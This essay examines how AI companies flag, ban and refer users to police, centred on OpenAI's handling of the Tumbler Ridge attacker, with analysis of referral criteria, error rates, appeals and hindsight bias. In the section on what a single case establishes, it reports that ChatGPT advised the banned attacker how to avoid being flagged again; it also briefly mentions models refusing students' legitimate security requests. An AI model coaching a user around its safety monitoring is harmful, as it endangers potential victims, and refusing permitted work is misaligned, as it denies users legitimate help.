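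OpenAI may have applied the literal wording of its rule correctly. The attack came eight months later and at a different place, so the danger may not have been imminent in June 2025. But a rule that requires imminent danger will miss anyone who takes months to act.

Thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026 allege that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs say the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger under the existing rule, and the company needs to protect their judgment from other departments.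 If OpenAI is right, the rule was too narrow and needs to be broadened. More evidence may emerge, since OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

### How the referral rule changed

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would refer the same account to police if it were discovered today. It had loosened its criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The change therefore probably came before the attack, while the June case stayed closed. OpenAI did not say whether it had rechecked cases closed under the older criteria. Solomon replied that he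 had not yet seen a detailed plan for meeting the company's commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

| Date | When OpenAI tells the police | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | None |
| Before February 26, 2026 | Similar wording, but the user need not mention target, means and timing | Outside experts help with difficult cases |
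| April 28, 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | OpenAI publishes its review process, including a deeper investigation that uses structured risk criteria |
| October 30, 2026 | No announced change | Less detail on past attacks, limits for teenagers, automatic ending of chats |

OpenAI kept the key words "imminent" and "credible" in the rule throughout but changed what evidence counts as meeting them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published wording how strict OpenAI is, because a company could double or halve its referrals without rewriting the rule.

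The October measures affect answers and accounts. ChatGPT will stop reconstructing past mass attacks or comparing in detail how much harm they caused, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as OpenAI is quoted by Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Like safe completions, this gives everyone the same limited answer, so historians and journalists will lose some useful information. Teenagers will also lose practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests that they mean harm.

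Other parts of the October package still depend on judging the person. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't define a warning sign. OpenAI can also end a chat and later pause the account. It could use this milder response in far less certain cases than a ban, because a person who is wrongly cut off can start another chat.

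### Referrals that OpenAI presents as useful

When OpenAI announced the October limits, it wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. Rijo describes both, one of which is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Police can often confirm cyberstalking because there is usually a known victim who can say whether threats arrived and from whom. The referral then leads to evidence the company never had.

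The other case is harder to classify. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

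His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence might be a threat or might continue a story that the chatbot had begun. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a father spent almost eight weeks in custody because of it. Counting the case as a success assumes that he is guilty, which the justice system hasn't settled.

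The dates also suggest that this case was not among the more than 200 referrals that OpenAI counted for the third quarter, the figure that the story accompanied. If the man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, the authorities detained him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter began.

### A grant application with an unknown purpose

Anthropic closed the account behind the chikungunya grant proposal because the user had hidden their location and the purpose of the work, but it did not establish what the user wanted. The hidden location is the weaker evidence of harmful intent. Anthropic bans people for using Claude from unsupported regions, so a harmless scientist in one of them has to hide their location to use the model at all. If most scientists there do so, a hidden location is little evidence that a particular one is dangerous. A harmless scientist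 has less reason to hide the purpose of the research, although one whose ordinary questions kept triggering the biology filters might do that too.

Closing the account treats the case as misuse by default when the evidence doesn't settle it. That may be reasonable when the work involves a pathogen, since a missed case could be catastrophic and the researcher can still apply for the grant without Claude. But people who repeat the label tend to state it with more certainty. The Free Press Journal's headline said Anthropic had blocked scientists from using Claude "For Bioweapons Research", which is more than the company had established.

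The researcher could in principle supply the missing facts, such as confirmation from a funding agency that it had received the proposal, or from the university's biosafety committee that it had approved the work. An appeal that asked for such documents could settle some of these cases, but would be unlikely to settle one in which a state weapons programme controls the university.

### Wrong flags and failed appeals

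In 2022 The New York Times described the case of a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a swollen groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed the account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, his family photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

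The pictures were new, so a classifier must have flagged them. Its mistake is less surprising than the failed appeal. The father had a medical record that explained the photographs and, later, the police's conclusion in his favor. Google still did not restore his access, although few wrongly flagged people will have better evidence.

Bans for other kinds of misuse are harder to check. In 2026 some users complained online that AI services had banned them by mistake for "cyber abuse". These complaints are unverified, and outsiders see only the user's side because the company won't publish the conversations. The complaints are plausible, given how often models refused the student defenders' legitimate requests, but an actual intruder would make much the same complaint.

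Appeal figures narrow the range of possible error rates only a little. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. If everyone who didn't appeal was banned correctly, and every reversal corrected a mistake, about 0.4% of the bans were wrong, which is the minimum. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The second assumption is probably far too pessimistic, since a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and neither estimate accounts for appeals the company wrongly rejected.

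### What "over 200 referrals" leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every six million of its approximately 1.2 billion weekly users. The company didn't break the referrals down by country or outcome, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. It also didn't publish the number of flags, human reviews or police-confirmed threats.

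Without those figures, the count is compatible with very different systems. The table shows three invented companies that each made 200 referrals.

| | Real threats among the 200 | Real threats not referred | Precision | Share of real threats referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| Company B | 160 | 1,440 | 80% | 10% |
| Company C | 10 | 2 | 5% | 83% |

Company B's referrals are mostly justified, but it misses nine threats in ten. Company C finds nearly every threat and also sends the police to 190 people who posed none. A rise from 200 to 400 referrals could mean that violence increased, that OpenAI found more of it, or that OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring people.

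OpenAI already publishes more useful figures on the requests it receives from governments than on the referrals it makes. Its report for July to December 2025 lists ten emergency requests for user data, of which the company granted one, and 75 requests for the content of conversations, of which it granted 62. The same layout, showing both the total number of cases and the number that led to action, would work for referrals.

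The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with an update every six months. It promises anonymised examples and "relevant data" but hasn't committed itself to particular figures. Examples chosen by OpenAI would say little about how often its decisions are right. To allow a judgment on that, the report would need to include:

- the number of accounts at each stage, from automated flag to human review, deeper investigation, ban and referral
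- what the police concluded about the referred users, with separate totals for confirmed threats, unfounded ones, unsettled ones and cases in which the police never replied
- the typical time between the first worrying message and the review, and between the review and the referral
- the number of appeals against bans for violence, and how many succeeded
- the number of second accounts that banned users opened, and how long OpenAI took to find them
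- the result of rechecking a random sample of flags that reviewers had dismissed

The last item is the only one that addresses missed warnings directly, and it would be weak, because a sample of dismissed flags will rarely contain a future attacker. OpenAI could also use government data requests. It received 620 for basic account data and 146 for conversation content in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. The company could count how many of those requests concerned users it had earlier flagged for violence but not referred. The match would be partial, because many requests will be about fraud or other crimes, and some attackers die before anyone investigates their accounts. It would still be the closest thing to a record of what happened to the people whose flags OpenAI dismissed.

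OpenAI would also have to keep its definitions the same from one report to the next. Otherwise, a looser definition of a threat could look like an increase in violence.

### Why cases chosen by outcome mislead

The public learned about the June 2025 flag only because of the attack. If the user had lost interest in violence, the record would show only a banned account. Newspapers don't report on people who wrote similar things but harmed nobody, and companies don't publish those conversations.

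This selection makes a warning look more informative than it was. Looking back from attacks shows how often attackers give warning signs, which is like a true-positive rate. The staff in June 2025 had to judge how often people who give such signs go on to attack, which is like precision. Every attacker in a set of news stories may have written about guns beforehand, even if only one in thousands of people who write about guns attacks anyone.

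Mother Jones, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a group of company leaders met in the summer of 2025 to examine about ten cases. Suppose the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them and none of the other nine users attacked anyone. Referring all ten would have had a precision of 10%, which is high for so rare a crime. If the leaders examined ten such cases every month and only one in a whole year led to an attack, precision would fall to 1 in 120, or 0.8%, close to that of the flags in the running example. Journalists had a reason to ask about that summer, but nobody has published the number of cases from the other months.

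Hindsight also changes how people read the messages. Someone who knows about the attack will find the mention of a real mall chilling. A reviewer in June 2025 saw the same words before the attack, and had probably read other violent fiction set in real places that week. Psychologists use the term *hindsight bias* for the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is weak evidence that its new criteria work, because the company made it knowing which case the criteria had to catch. In a better test, reviewers who don't know the outcomes would apply the new criteria to the closed cases from 2025, including this one. The useful result would be the total number of referrals. The new criteria would be a clear improvement if the reviewers referred the Tumbler Ridge account and 15 others, but if they referred it along with 5,000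 others, OpenAI would be finding it only by reporting nearly everyone.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction. Cases of innocent people become public when someone with a sympathetic story and good documents talks to a reporter. The San Francisco father is no more representative of the people Google reports than the Tumbler Ridge attacker is of people who write violent scenarios. A successful referral may leave nothing for the news to cover, because a prevented attack looks the same as one that nobody would have carried out.

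### What a single case can establish

The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT on a second account after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI tries to detect people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after her name became public. Mother Jones reports that she had used it to discuss violence for about eight months, and that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. She learned from the ban that the company was watching, but nobody else was alerted. Bans work best on people who accept them, such as a wrongly banned student, and worst on people determined to continue. So a company that bans someone for suspected violence without referring them to police needs to look for their next account, at least for some months.

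The case also shows that the relevant facts can be spread across institutions. Police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. OpenAI had the violent scenarios and the police knew about the guns, but neither had both pieces of information until after the attack. Better reviewing at OpenAI alone wouldn't have closed this gap, because a reviewer could have understood the conversation fully and still not known about the guns.

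A correct flag can come too late to prevent harm, and individual cases show delays that averages would hide. The Brazilian man's alleged conversations lasted two months, and it isn't public when OpenAI first flagged them or how long it took to act. For teenagers, the person who needs the warning may be a parent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on a similar notice for pauses. According to CNA, a study by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that earlier alerts from ChatGPT's teen version about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often reached parents late or not at all.

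The San Francisco case shows that a company can receive decisive evidence and still leave its decision in place. OpenAI states that people can appeal its enforcement decisions and that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", although an appeal should also be able to reverse the outcome. A useful appeals process would send the case to a different reviewer, let the user add outside evidence, and reopen the case automatically when the police clear the user.

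A referral has no comparable appeal. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before complying with a government demand for their data, unless the law forbids it or the notice could cause danger. Its published referral process includes no such promise. Telling a potential attacker about a referral in advance would be reckless, but that reason for secrecy no longer applies once the police have decided there is no threat. Notifying the person then would let them correct the record and would give OpenAI a reason to find out what the police concluded.

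### Arguments over the threshold

The case for referring more people begins with the size of the harm. In the pessimistic version of the example above, one of 120 reviewed cases leads to an attack. If the police can prevent one in four attacks they are warned about, referring all 120 is worthwhile when an attack is more than 476 times as bad as one needless police contact. Many people would accept that ratio for an attack that kills eight people, six of them children, if the contact is a polite visit.

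A second argument is that the company doesn't have to be sure, because the police can check. If a record of removed firearms is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people with flagged accounts, the 1 in 120 becomes about 1 in 7 for a user with such a record. The company can't calculate this because it doesn't have the record. Its threshold should therefore reflect how much the police could learn by checking, as well as how dangerous the conversation looks by itself. This is the best argument for dropping the imminence requirement, because a threat that is months away leaves time to check.

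People who favour a higher threshold object first to the assumption that police contact is harmless. The Brazilian case led to 54 days in custody. In some countries, a foreign company's report that someone has discussed attacking police officers could have much worse consequences, and an armed visit to a person in a mental health crisis can end in a death. Israel National News reports that OpenAI weighs privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily. If one needless contact in 100 is ten times as bad as a polite visit, the average harm hardly changes. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the average harm is about 11 times higher, and the ratio of 476 rises to more than 5,000.

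They can also point out that the Tumbler Ridge police already knew the attacker and had once taken guns from the home. Another report might have prompted a new visit, or it might have been filed with earlier concerns. A warning about a mall might have directed attention to the wrong place. Nobody can find out what another report would have changed. The assumed one in four could easily be one in 40, which would raise the ratio tenfold.

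The last major objection is that police referrals may deter users who pose no threat. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that they would never act on, and some of them want help. If they expect a police visit, they may stop writing about these thoughts or move to a service that has no monitoring, and both the help and the warning signs would be lost. No published figures show how large this effect is. It probably depends less on the number of referrals than on how many people hear about one that went badly.

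The two sides disagree most about how many reviewed accounts lead to violence, what the police do with referrals, and what happens to the people who turn out to be harmless. Better records could narrow these disagreements. OpenAI is well placed to collect data on how many accounts lead to violence, but only police forces can supply the rest. OpenAI agreed to a request from Canada's ministers for a direct point of contact with the Canadian police. This channel would be more useful if the police also had to report back what they found.

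There is also disagreement about who should make these decisions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. He argues that letting companies regulate themselves is riskier than requiring them to report violent threats. In February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

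A legal duty to report threats would remove the suspicion that a public relations team can overrule an investigator, but its effect would depend on the penalties. If a company can be sued or fined for failing to pass on a warning but not for a needless referral, it will refer almost every flag that reaches a reviewer. The police would then have to sort threats from fiction with less of the conversation than the company had. BKA officers can usually judge a reported picture by looking at it, but to judge a report of a violent conversation, an officer would often have to visit the person.
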